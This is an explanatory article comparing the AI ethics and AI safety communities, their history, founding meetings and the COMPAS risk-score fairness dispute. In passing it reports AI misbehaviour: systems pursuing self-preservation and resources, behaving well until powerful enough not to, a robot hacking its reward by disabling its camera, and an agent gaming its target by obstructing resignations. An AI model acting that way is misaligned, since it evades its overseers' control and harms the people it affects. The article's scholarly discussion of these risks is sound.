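# AI ethics and AI safety: two research communities, their disputes and their cooperation

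## What AI ethics and AI safety mean, and the ideas behind each

AI ethics and AI safety are research communities that study the harms artificial intelligence can cause and how to prevent them. Researchers in AI ethics work mostly on systems already in use, such as software that scores job applicants or recognises faces. They study discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions for which nobody is held responsible. Researchers in AI safety work on keeping increasingly capable systems under control and on preventing accidents, misuse and catastrophe, including human extinction. Much of their effort goes into alignment, which means making a system pursue what its designers or users intend.

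People dispute both labels, and many researchers fit both or neither. Olle Häggström, a mathematician who places himself mainly on the safety side, calls the difference "mostly one of emphasis" in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024). In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini want AI safety to include any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including research on bias and privacy. They acknowledge that people in the field often use the term more narrowly, for catastrophic risks from future systems. Silva and Oduro used a similarly narrow definition to sort 69,290 conference papers in *Whose Safety?* (2026), but they object to it because it excludes racial harm.

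Counting researchers doesn't settle the matter either. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) classed 51 per cent of 4,564 authors with at least two relevant papers as "mixed". That figure is generous, because they scored papers by keywords and one term from each list was enough. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers. They asked them to choose between technical, sociotechnical, governance and normative work instead of ethics and safety, so as not to leave out people who belong to neither camp.

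### The tradition behind AI ethics

In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published a paper that sorted bias in computer systems by its source. Preexisting bias comes from social institutions and practices, as when a lender that has always marked down one district builds that practice into its software. Technical bias comes from technical constraints, as when a screen has room for only ten results and favours whatever sorts first. Emergent bias arises only when a system is used, so an engineer who inspects only the code will miss it. For example, a hospital may apply a tool built around one population to another.

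A second source was American anti-discrimination law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers both intentional discrimination in employment and "disparate impact", which occurs when a practice falls more heavily on a protected group, whatever the employer intended. The employer can defend such a practice as a business necessity, and the plaintiff can respond by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative. Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, argued that data-driven decisions expose a tension between two theories of the law's purpose. On the anticlassification theory, the law should stop decision-makers from sorting people by race or sex. On the antisubordination theory, it should undo practices that keep a group in a lower position. Deleting the race column from a database satisfies the anticlassification theory, but it may do nothing to meet the antisubordination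 theory's aim if postcodes carry the same information.

The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term intersectionality in 1989 for disadvantage that appears only where categories overlap. One of her examples was a lawsuit by Black women against General Motors, which had hired white women but no Black women before 1964. The court saw no sex discrimination because the company had hired women, and it would not let the plaintiffs combine race and sex in a single claim. An auditor of an AI system can make the same mistake by checking results for women and for Black people but not for Black women specifically.

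AI ethics researchers took the view that AI is *sociotechnical* from science and technology studies, the field that examines how societies and their machines shape each other. On this view, harm depends on both the software and the institution that uses it. Two clinics might buy the same program for predicting who will miss an appointment. One telephones the patients at the top of the list and offers them transport. The other double-books those patients' slots, so they wait longest when they do come. The program and its error rate are the same in both clinics, but only the second clinic's patients are worse off.

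Three books brought this approach to a wide audience. Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018) examined the degrading results that search engines returned for queries about Black girls. Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality* (2018) studied automated decisions in welfare, homeless services and child protection. Ruha Benjamin's *Race After Technology* (2019) described how tools that look neutral can preserve older racial hierarchies. All three books discuss institutions and their histories as much as software faults, which is one reason many people in AI ethics doubt that a better model would be enough to fix these problems.

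### The tradition behind AI safety

AI safety began with the British statistician I. J. Good's 1965 argument about hypothetical machines. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, making the first such machine the last invention people would need to make. Good added the condition, which Vernor Vinge later quoted in *Technological Singularity*, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

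Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turned that proviso into a research problem. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) argued that a powerful system could endanger people through indifference, rather than through the robot rebellion of science fiction, because it might have other uses for the scarce resources they need to live. Such a system might also behave well only until it was strong enough not to need to. They proposed "Friendly AI", which would come with guarantees about what a system is trying to do, since nobody can foresee every result of its actions. For example, an inspector can't tell from the code of the chess computer Deep Blue that it will beat Garry Kasparov, but can see that it searches for winning positions.

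Häggström describes the later form of the theory, which rests on two claims. The first is that almost any final goal is compatible with high intelligence, so an intelligent system may not have benevolent goals. The second is that some intermediate goals, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, help with nearly every final goal. Both claims draw on decision theory, the study of rational choice, in which an agent gives each possible outcome a value and a probability and picks the action with the highest expected value. How closely a trained neural network resembles such an agent is an open question, and much of the argument depends on the answer.

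### The expected-value argument

The same theory has guided people deciding what to work on. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines existential risks as those that threaten humanity's entire future and argues that even small reductions in them have enormous expected value.

Suppose a donor can fund one of two programmes. The first will certainly save 1,000 lives, and the second lowers the probability of human extinction by one in a million. With about 8 billion people alive, the second saves on average 8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000 lives, eight times as many as the first, although it will almost certainly make no difference.

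Bostrom also counted the people who would otherwise have lived later. His conservative figure, which leaves out space colonisation and minds run as software, is 10¹⁶ lives, or ten million billion. Cutting the risk by one millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) would then have an expected gain of 10⁸, or a hundred million, lives. If few people work on a risk, one more researcher might reduce it slightly, and on these numbers even a slight reduction is enough to make the work a priority. Yudkowsky (2015), in *The Value Loading Problem*, argued that superintelligence matters most "because that's where the utilons are", a utilon being a unit of value. He added that his concern did not imply that superintelligence would come soon.

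The standard objection is that nobody knows the probabilities, because extinction has no track record from which to estimate them. If the donor's one in a million is really one in a billion, the second programme saves an expected 8 of the people now alive, far fewer than the first. Counting future people makes the comparison less sensitive to such errors, but the estimate is no better founded. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, the second programme saves more lives if it cuts the risk by more than one part in ten trillion, and no evidence could show whether a grant does that, has no effect, or slightly raises the risk.

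Estimates of the value of preventing extinction are also open to doubt. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that they are inflated, and a simple model shows one way this can happen. Suppose every century of human life is worth *v* and carries the same extinction risk *r*. A future that begins with one more century is then worth v + (1 − r)v + (1 − r)²v + …, which adds up to v/r. Removing this century's risk altogether raises the chance of getting that future by r, so the gain is r × v/r = v, or one century's worth of life, however high the risk. To reach astronomical totals, a defender of these estimates must also assume that the risk is concentrated in the present period and will later fall close to zero.

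Defenders reply that leaving the probability out is also a judgement, since a planner who ignores a risk treats its probability as zero. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that nobody could confidently predict human-level AI within a few decades or rule it out, and that the stakes justified preparing for it. On its own, this argument would justify worrying about almost anything. A better argument does not rely on tiny probabilities. If the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone is one in a hundred, the expected death toll is 80 million, without counting future generations. The dispute is then about whether one in a hundred is a reasonable estimate, which depends on what AI systems can do and what goals they acquire. Häggström addresses this question, and calls it reckless to treat the uncertainty as a reason to assume that superhuman systems are decades away.

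Some people who care most about the far future also reject Bostrom's conclusion. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues from longtermist premises that many other interventions rival preventing extinction in expected value.

### One hiring model, two diagnoses

The founders of AI safety were aware of bias from the start. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2011) opens with the example of a bank whose software turns down Black mortgage applicants even though the bank has hidden their race from it, possibly because the software uses address data. A similar case, with invented numbers, shows the difference between the two traditions more clearly than definitions do.

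A company has records on 1,000 men and 1,000 women who applied for jobs with equal qualifications. Its managers hired 600 of the men and 300 of the women. Engineers delete the column for sex and train a model to predict whether a manager would hire an applicant. On records held back for testing, its predictions match the managers' decisions nine times in ten. The next year, from an equally qualified pool of the same size, the model recommends 580 men and 320 women.

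Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, explained to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission how hiring models can discriminate. Training treats past decisions as correct judgements of who is a good candidate. If managers used to reject graduates of women's colleges, a model will learn the pattern even if its data doesn't record sex. Past exclusion also leaves few examples of successful women to generalise from. And some useful predictors also indicate group membership. The firm Evolv found that distance between home and work predicted who would quit, but dropped it because neighbourhoods are racially segregated.

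An AI ethics researcher would fault the company for treating its own discriminatory record as a measure of merit and acting on the result. The researcher would first collect selection rates by group. Here women's rate is 55 per cent of men's, well under the four-fifths ratio that American agencies use as a rule of thumb for disparate impact. The researcher would also want separate rates for Black women, and would interview rejected applicants. Remedies include outside audits, notice to applicants, a right of appeal, a less discriminatory selection method, and not using a model at all.

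An AI safety researcher would see the main fault as a mis-specified objective. The company wanted people who would do the job well, but its engineers trained the model to favour applicants who resembled past hires. The researcher would test the model on kinds of applicant absent from the records, try to fool it with doctored CVs, and look inside it for the features that drive the score. To fix the fault, the researcher would choose a better training target, monitor the system, and give someone the authority to switch it off.

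Published work divides along roughly these lines. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 3,555 papers and found participatory methods almost only on the ethics side and most attempts to reverse-engineer a model's internal workings on the safety side. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify abstracts and report that 94 per cent of safety papers rely on automated metrics. The technical researchers whom Bo and colleagues surveyed tended to value studies of human subjects less than their colleagues did. Roytburg and Miller describe an engineer's objection that calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague to build into a model.

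Neither diagnosis is enough alone. If the engineers take the safety researcher's advice and train on later job performance, the new model will accurately predict what its owners wanted and still turn women away, because women at this company mostly got the night shift, where everyone's figures are poor. Barocas and Selbst describe such models as "too good" and note that disparate-impact law does not handle them cleanly. Suppose instead that auditors secure equal selection rates, and the company then turns the software into an agent that runs recruitment and staffing with the sole target of a low resignation rate. The agent could hit that target by avoiding anyone likely to get a better offer, or by making resignations hard to file. An audit of last year's recommendations would not reveal either tactic.

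### What the two communities share

Both communities are concerned with harm that nobody intended. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues that set much of the safety field's early technical agenda, is about "unintended and harmful behavior", as Harding and Kirk-Giannini note. Barocas and Selbst had argued a year earlier that discrimination by algorithm is almost always an "emergent property of the data mining process", which makes it hard to trace and to explain to a court.

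Researchers in both fields also distrust stand-in measures, such as the nine-in-ten agreement score in the hiring example. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found work in each field on unsuitable metrics, inflated benchmarks, opaque models and learning human values. Several of the technical researchers interviewed by Bo and colleagues complained that their peers reduce a complicated harm to one score.

Both communities are concerned with control. Safety researchers worry mainly that the people in charge of an AI system will lose control of it, while ethics researchers worry mainly that those people won't be accountable to everyone else. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had already raised the second worry in 2011, when they observed that officials avoid blame by relying on procedures that spread responsibility until no one can be held responsible. They warned that the verdict of a disinterested machine might protect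 officials even better.

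## How the two fields were founded, 2014 to 2019

The AI ethics and AI safety communities held their founding meetings three weeks apart, though people had worried about accountability and control long before 2014. On 12 December 2014, lawyers, computer scientists and policy advocates met in Montreal for a day to discuss discrimination by machine learning. On 2 January 2015, AI researchers, company founders and philosophers arrived in San Juan, Puerto Rico, for a long weekend on the future of AI.

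### Montreal and the road to FAccT

The Montreal meeting was a workshop at NIPS (now NeurIPS), a leading machine-learning conference. *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, Hardt and Barocas's outline for the day, discussed a White House review of "big data" that President Obama had ordered earlier in 2014. The review had warned that automated decisions could discriminate unintentionally and had asked for more technical expertise to prevent this. Hardt and Barocas wanted machine-learning researchers to work out which mathematical properties make a classifier fair, and how to test whether an existing one complies with a policy.

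mathbabe's *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), an eyewitness report by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil on her blog, describes the talks. Michael Tschantz and Anupam Datta had set up browsers with no history to pose as men and women who differed in nothing else. Google showed the "men" far more advertisements about jobs paying over $200,000, most of them really for career coaching. The experiment could not separate Google's part in this from the advertisers', and the audience argued over whether such a result means much when the algorithm and the advertising budgets change by the hour. Sorelle Friedler and two colleagues proposed ranking applicants within their own group and keeping only each person's percentile, which O'Neil recognised as affirmative action by another route. Ed Felten and Joshua Kroll proposed encrypted records that could prove an institution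 had applied the same rule to everyone. As O'Neil noted, such a proof leaves open whether the rule is fair.

The workshop, known as FAT/ML, met every year until FAT/ML (2018) in Stockholm. It accepted four-page papers and left authors free to publish them elsewhere. That suited a new subject, but the workshop produced no publication of record. Barocas and others therefore started a full conference, FAT*. The asterisk was a wildcard covering FAT/ML and similar workshops on recommender systems and language processing. The conference opened at New York University's law school on 23 February 2018. FAT* (2018) accepted 17 peer-reviewed papers, and its organisers expected more than 450 people. One prize went to a mathematical study of the trade-off between fairness and accuracy, and another to a case study of software that helps a Pennsylvania county screen reports of child maltreatment. Google,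 Facebook, the MacArthur Foundation and others helped pay for the event. According to ACM FAccT's *2019 Committees* page, the conference took its present name, FAccT, immediately after its 2020 meeting in Barcelona.

Other organisations formed around the conference. On 7 July 2016 Kate Crawford of Microsoft and Meredith Whittaker of Google chaired AI Now, a symposium hosted by the White House and NYU's Information Law Institute. Its subtitle was "The Social and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies in the Near-Term" (NYU Law, *NYU's Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium*, 2016). Crawford told the audience that the questions were who benefits from these systems, who decides how they work and who faces the risks. She and Whittaker developed the symposium into the AI Now Institute, launched at NYU on 15 November 2017. Its partners included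 the American Civil Liberties Union, and the head of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund sat on its advisory board (NYU Tandon, *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches*). The institute separated from NYU in 2022 and now refuses corporate money.

Joy Buolamwini, then at MIT, founded the Algorithmic Justice League in 2016 to combine research on biased software with public campaigning. A year later Timnit Gebru and Rediet Abebe founded Black in AI, a network for Black researchers in a field that had very few. By 2019 Gebru sat on the executive committee of FAT* and Abebe on its programme committee.

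### From Puerto Rico to Asilomar

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014 by the physicist Max Tegmark and others, organised the San Juan meeting with support from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The scientific committee included the three founders of DeepMind, Google's research director and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. According to FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers admitted no journalists and forbade participants to share one another's statements, so that people would speak candidly. The first full day covered economics. The second covered how and when human-level AI might arrive, then the intelligence explosion, with Bostrom and Elon Musk among the speakers and Yudkowsky on the panel. The last morning dealt with law and ethics, chiefly liability and autonomous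 weapons.

An open letter then called for AI that is robust and beneficial. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) reported in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* that leaders in AI, law, economics and risk research signed it. The letter came with a list of research priorities, and Musk gave FLI $10 million to fund work on them.

Several people who attended the conference founded the next organisations. Musk and Ilya Sutskever helped start OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory in December 2015. Russell set up the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016. Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt joined four researchers from Google and OpenAI to write the field's early technical agenda.

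Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, sorted accidents, their word for unintended harm, by where the design went wrong, using a fictional robot that cleans offices:

- The objective may be wrong. A robot with points only for moving a box may knock over a vase on the way (a negative side effect), and one with points for seeing no mess may switch off its own camera (reward hacking).
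- The objective may be right but too expensive to check often. The robot should bin sweet wrappers and keep mobile phones, but it can't ask about every object (scalable oversight).
- The learning may go wrong. The robot may try a wet mop on an electrical socket (unsafe exploration), or carry habits from an office to a factory floor where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

They discussed possible solutions in the same detail. To prevent side effects, a designer might subtract from the robot's score a penalty proportional to d(s, s₀), the distance between the room's current state and its starting state. The robot would then spare the vase, but it would also have a reason to stop a colleague from moving a chair, because any change lowers its score. The designer can remove that incentive by measuring the distance from the state the room would be in if the robot had done nothing. But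 doing nothing isn't always safe, for example when the robot is holding a heavy box.

This change of tone was deliberate. *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016), which announced the paper on Google's research blog, called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative". In an interview for FLI (Conn, 2016, *Transcript*), Amodei said he had found Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought-provoking, but believed a machine-learning researcher should for now stick to the kinds of system that already existed.

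In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a follow-up meeting at Asilomar, California, with a two-day workshop for its grant recipients and then a larger conference. FLI had already drawn up a list of principles from published reports on managing AI and revised it after surveying the participants. Small groups reworked the list at the meeting, and the organisers kept only the principles that at least nine in ten participants supported. The final list had 23 principles (CSER 2017). They cover personal privacy and transparency in court decisions as well as self-improving systems, but none mentions discrimination.

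### How each field grew

By 2018 a researcher who had measured bias in software could send a paper to the FAT* conference, where independent reviewers would judge it. Anyone could submit, and an accepted paper counted towards an academic career. The organisers also accommodated other disciplines by letting authors present a paper without publishing it in the proceedings, as danah boyd, who co-chaired a track for social science, law and policy, pointed out. This mattered to lawyers and sociologists because, unlike computer scientists, they build careers on journal articles, and many journals won't take work that has already appeared.

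Even so, computing dominated at first. Only one of the eight tracks in 2019 was for law, policy and critical analysis. A call for papers for the 2020 conference described the event as "Primarily a Computer Science + Law conference" and announced a new track for the social sciences and humanities. According to the call, scholars in those disciplines had objected that a computational tweak would not make a system fair. Including them broadened what counted as a result, so a study of how a welfare office used its software could now appear alongside a theorem about error rates. Likely readers of such a study included regulators, journalists and civil rights lawyers.

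AI safety had no equivalent. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found no peer-reviewed conference devoted exclusively to it even in 2025, so they gathered many of their safety papers from the websites of 35 laboratories and of individual researchers. Much of the newest work appeared as preprints or as posts on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky started in 2009. The Alignment Forum, a more technical companion site, opened in 2018. People entered the field by winning a grant, joining an institute or company team, or writing posts that others in the field thought worth answering. These routes were quick and open to people without academic credentials, but a law professor searching scholarly databases would miss much of the field's thinking.

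A result in safety could be an argument, a research agenda or an experiment. In 2017, Christiano, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind produced an influential experiment in which they taught a simulated figure to do a backflip without writing down an objective. A person watched pairs of short clips and chose the better one, about 900 times, and the system learned from those choices what to aim for. This was a direct attempt at scalable oversight by teams with the computers and engineers to run it, and its first readers were other people building such systems. The work appeared at NIPS, as safety researchers used peer review when their results fitted a general machine-learning conference.

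How the two fields admitted people and circulated work probably did more to keep them apart than where their researchers worked or who funded them. Safety researchers had little professional reason to read conference papers on discrimination law, and ethics researchers had little reason to follow a forum whose debates assumed that readers knew years of earlier posts. The fields were not divided between universities and companies, since Google helped to fund FAT* and both founders of AI Now worked for large technology firms.

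### Early contacts

A few people belonged to both circles. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, gave the opening talk on AI and law in Puerto Rico and chaired the law track at FAT* in 2019. Adrian Weller, a Cambridge machine-learning researcher, also attended the Puerto Rico meeting and chaired a track at FAT* 2019.

*Concrete Problems* acknowledged the other field. "We strongly support work on privacy, security, fairness, economics, and policy," Amodei and colleagues wrote, but they concentrated on accidents. Near the end they listed privacy, fairness and transparency among related topics and expected useful overlap. They were dividing the labour and did not claim that accidents mattered more. But a reader who took "AI safety" to mean the paper's five problems would conclude that discrimination was a different subject.

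Amodei's own account of his motives makes that boundary look less natural. He told FLI that two kinds of failure had drawn him to safety. Speech recognisers that worked well for unaccented Americans did terribly on accented speech, and in 2015 Google's photo software had labelled Black people as gorillas. Both are standard examples of bias. Amodei saw them as examples of how a system that is accurate on average can fail unpredictably in use because of faults in the classifier and the training data.

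In *There is a blind spot in AI research*, a comment article in *Nature*, Crawford and Calo (2016) cited Google's quick adjustment of its algorithm after the same photo-labelling error as an example of "deploy and comply", in which companies release a system first and repair it after complaints. They put Google's proposal for a "red button" to halt a system that seemed to be getting out of control in the same category. The proposal came from AI safety research by Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind, who had both been in Puerto Rico.

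In "There is a blind spot in AI research" (Nature, 2016), Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo argued that fears about future AI were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already used in hospitals and courtrooms. There were no agreed methods for assessing the lasting effects of these systems on people. Crawford and Calo proposed a "social-systems analysis" that would draw on law, sociology and the views of the people affected, and would ask whether a system should be built at all. One of their examples was a program for predicting which pneumonia patients would develop complications, which advised doctors to send asthma patients home even though asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital had always sent these patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in its records of people who had needed further care, and the program rated them as low-risk.

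Amodei and colleagues' third category, which includes decisions made from poorly curated training data, would also cover this case. A safety engineer would correct the data, while Crawford and Calo would also examine the hospital guidelines and insurance policies that shaped the records. The article's evidence for the claim about distraction is thin, because it shows that hypothetical scenarios received a great deal of public attention and that deployed systems lacked scrutiny, but not that the first caused the second. Conn, who had watched all four of the White House workshops on AI that Crawford and Calo helped to organise, had the opposite complaint. She said that speaker after speaker had insisted on discussing only short-term issues and then raised control, transparency and bias, which she thought mattered for advanced AI too.

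The most direct reply from the ethics side to the *Concrete Problems* agenda was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024). Raji and Dobbe matched each of three problems with a real failure and asked what the original definitions missed. They accepted much of the vocabulary but argued that it needed a sociotechnical frame to explain how systems and their safeguards fail in practice.

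In September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft tried to bring the two subjects together by forming the Partnership on AI to develop shared standards. Crawford and Calo welcomed its invitation to ethicists and civil-society groups, but worried that firms would remain free to test their systems on the public. AI Now later joined, and the Partnership's *AI Now Institute* page lists "safety and critical infrastructure" among its four research areas. In 2019 the Partnership's staff published a critical report on risk-assessment software in American criminal courts and released SafeLife, a game-like environment for testing whether an AI agent avoids side effects. The two projects were separate and had different readers, a pattern Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call "compartmentalized coexistence", meaning that groups share an institution without working through their disagreements.

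DeepMind's founders had made an ethics board a condition of selling the company to Google. In *The Rise of AI Ethics*, published in Public Seminar, Asaro reports that Google disclosed little about the board, though according to a leak, Bostrom was a member. Asaro infers that the board dealt mainly with superintelligence, and finds this ironic because Google made its money by using people's data to target advertising. In October 2017 DeepMind opened a separate research unit, DeepMind Ethics & Society, under Verity Harding and Sean Legassick, who had also been in Puerto Rico. Its themes included fairness and the management of AI risk, but it had no authority over Google's products.

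The longest-lasting of these contacts was the conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). In January 2015 The Conversation's *Artificial Intelligence should benefit society, not create threats* announced a first international workshop on AI and ethics at the annual meeting of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. That association and the Association for Computing Machinery held the first AIES in February 2018, three weeks before FAT* opened. The AIES programme chairs included Huw Price, a co-founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Francesca Rossi, who had helped to organise the Puerto Rico meeting. By July 2025 AIES had published 833 papers and FAccT 937. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh count all of them as AI ethics, including any AIES papers on safety.

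## The COMPAS dispute: when is a risk score fair?

On 23 May 2016, the American news organisation ProPublica alleged that a widely used courtroom software program was biased against Black defendants. The program, COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), estimates how likely a person is to offend again. Northpointe, now called equivant, sells it to courts, jails and parole boards.

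Broward County in Florida used COMPAS mainly to help decide whom to release before trial. Staff usually filled in a survey of more than 130 questions within a day of a defendant's arrival in jail. The software then gave separate scores from 1 to 10 for the risk of any new offence, of a violent offence and of failing to appear in court. Northpointe labelled scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Most of the survey does not affect these scores. In 2018, after two researchers had described COMPAS as a model with 137 inputs, equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* explained that most of the questions identify a person's needs and do not predict risk.

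### What ProPublica counted

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) begins with Brisha Borden, whom police arrested at 18 after she and a friend tried to ride off on a child's bicycle and scooter, together worth $80. COMPAS rated her high risk, but two years later she had no new charges. ProPublica presented the statistical case in a companion piece, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

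The reporters used Florida's open-records law to get the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 who were awaiting trial. They downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. When they checked a random sample of 400, they found errors in 3.75 per cent. A reoffender, for their purposes, was anyone booked into jail for a new offence within two years, not counting traffic tickets or missed court dates. They treated medium and high scores alike as "high", because Northpointe's guide told users that supervisors take more interest in both than in low scores. After they had dropped people with too short a record, 7,214 remained, including these:

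| | Scored low | Scored high |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendants, no new arrest | 990 | 805 |
| Black defendants, new arrest | 532 | 1,369 |
| White defendants, no new arrest | 1,139 | 349 |
| White defendants, new arrest | 461 | 505 |

ProPublica calculated error rates along the rows of the table. Of the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had scored 805 as high risk, a false positive rate of 44.85 per cent. For white defendants the rate was 23.45 per cent, or 349 out of 1,488. COMPAS made the opposite error more often for white defendants, scoring 48 per cent of white reoffenders as low risk, compared with 28 per cent of Black reoffenders.

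The reporters also fitted a regression that controlled for age, sex, prior offences, the seriousness of the charge and later reoffending. Black defendants were still 45 per cent more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score. This is weaker evidence than the table, because the remaining gap could come from survey answers that the regression did not include.

### Northpointe's reply

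Northpointe's researchers, William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan, used the same table to compare how often high scores proved right for each group, which is what an official who sees a high score wants to know. Of the 2,174 Black defendants with high scores, 1,369 (63 per cent) were arrested again, compared with 505 of the 854 white defendants with high scores (59 per cent). The score therefore roughly satisfies predictive parity, meaning that a "high risk" label is right equally often for each group. Anthony Flores and two co-authors defended COMPAS on the related ground of calibration, which requires that people with the same score, from 1 to 10, have the same chance of rearrest whatever their race.

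Both sides accepted the numbers, since ProPublica had published the 63 and 59 per cent itself, but they disagreed about whether the defendant's question or the judge's matters more. A defendant who will not reoffend wants to know the chance of being wrongly labelled high risk, which in Broward County was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. A judge can't know in advance who will reoffend, and so wants a high-risk label to imply the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race.

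COMPAS failed Northpointe's own standard, however, when men were compared with women. ProPublica estimated that 61.2 per cent of men in the top score band reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5 per cent of women in that band. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, which Broward did not use.

### Why no score could satisfy both

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that simple arithmetic ties the two standards together. Take a group of N people and let p be its base rate, the share who are arrested again. Let FNR be the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom the software scores as low. It then correctly scores pN × (1 − FNR) people as high. Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of high scores that prove right. For each correct high score there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so the number of wrong ones is pN × (1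 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people with no new arrest gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The base rate in ProPublica's data was 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. With the unrounded figures, the formula reproduces both of ProPublica's results:

- Black defendants: 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 0.448
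- White defendants: 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 = 0.235

Suppose Northpointe rebuilt COMPAS so that, in each group, 61 per cent of high scores proved right and the software missed 37.4 per cent of reoffenders, which are the actual figures for all defendants together. The last two factors would then be identical for both groups, but the first would still be 1.059 for Black defendants and 0.649 for white defendants, so the false positive rates would be 42 and 26 per cent. Northpointe could equalise these rates and keep predictive parity only by giving high scores to white reoffenders 1.63 times as often as to Black reoffenders, for example to 82 per cent of them against 50 per cent. The false negative rates would then be unequal. As long as the base rates differ and the predictions are imperfect, predictive parity, equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates cannot all hold.

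Unequal base rates explain only part of the gap that ProPublica found. In the formula, they alone account for a ratio of 1.63 between the two false positive rates, but the actual ratio was 1.91. The rest arose because COMPAS flagged 72 per cent of Black reoffenders and only 52 per cent of white ones. High scores were slightly more accurate for Black defendants, which partly offset this difference. Moving the cut-off does not help much either. Chouldechova found large differences in the error rates even when only scores of 8 and above counted as high, as some critics thought they should.

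Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, reached a similar result for scores that express a probability, without a cut-off. They set three conditions. Among people given a 60 per cent risk, for example, about 60 per cent of each group should turn out to reoffend. Reoffenders should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who do not reoffend. They proved that a method can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or if both groups reoffend at the same rate, and that it can come close to meeting them only if it is close to one of those two cases. The proof applies equally to estimates made by human judges and by software.

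The effect of the unequal errors depends on how officials use the score. Chouldechova analysed a simple policy that gives defendants with high scores a harsher penalty. If the penalty were ten extra days in jail, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve on average about two more days than white defendants who would not have reoffended (10 × (0.4485 − 0.2345)). If a high score instead brought help, such as a place on a treatment programme, the same error rates would favour Black defendants.

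### What the records measured

ProPublica's data contained a mistake that nobody publicly pointed out for three years. Barenstein (2019) identified it in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* by plotting the defendants by assessment date. The reporters had collected arrests only up to 1 April 2016, so nobody assessed after 1 April 2014 had two full years of follow-up. They correctly dropped such people if they had no new arrest but kept 998 who had one, which raised the two-year rearrest rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent.

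Correcting the data did not change the false positive rates, because they depend only on people with no new arrest, and it hardly changed the false negative rates. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds. The correction weakened Northpointe's defence, because 55 per cent of high scores proved right for Black defendants and 49 per cent for white defendants, which widened the gap from four percentage points to six. The base rates fell to 43 per cent for Black defendants and 30 per cent for white defendants. They are still unequal, so the impossibility result still applies. Barenstein points out that Northpointe had used the faulty file in its reply without noticing the error.

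*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) also questioned whether COMPAS satisfies predictive parity. It reanalysed the data and found a statistically significant difference in predictive parity between Black and white defendants at the cut-off ProPublica had used, although it relied on the file that Barenstein had shown to be faulty. The difference means that a high score overstates the danger from white defendants relative to Black defendants, so it does not support ProPublica's charge.

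A deeper problem is that the data record arrests, which depend on where police patrol and whom they stop as well as on who commits crimes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, used causal methods, which try to separate the effect of race from that of factors merely correlated with it. They found racial bias in the Broward data and more of it in the predictions of common statistical models. Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues had argued in 2017 that meeting the usual fairness criteria means giving up some public safety. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that this cost is a loss of accuracy at predicting arrests. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a fairness rule that makes a model match the arrest records less closely may make it more accurate about crime.

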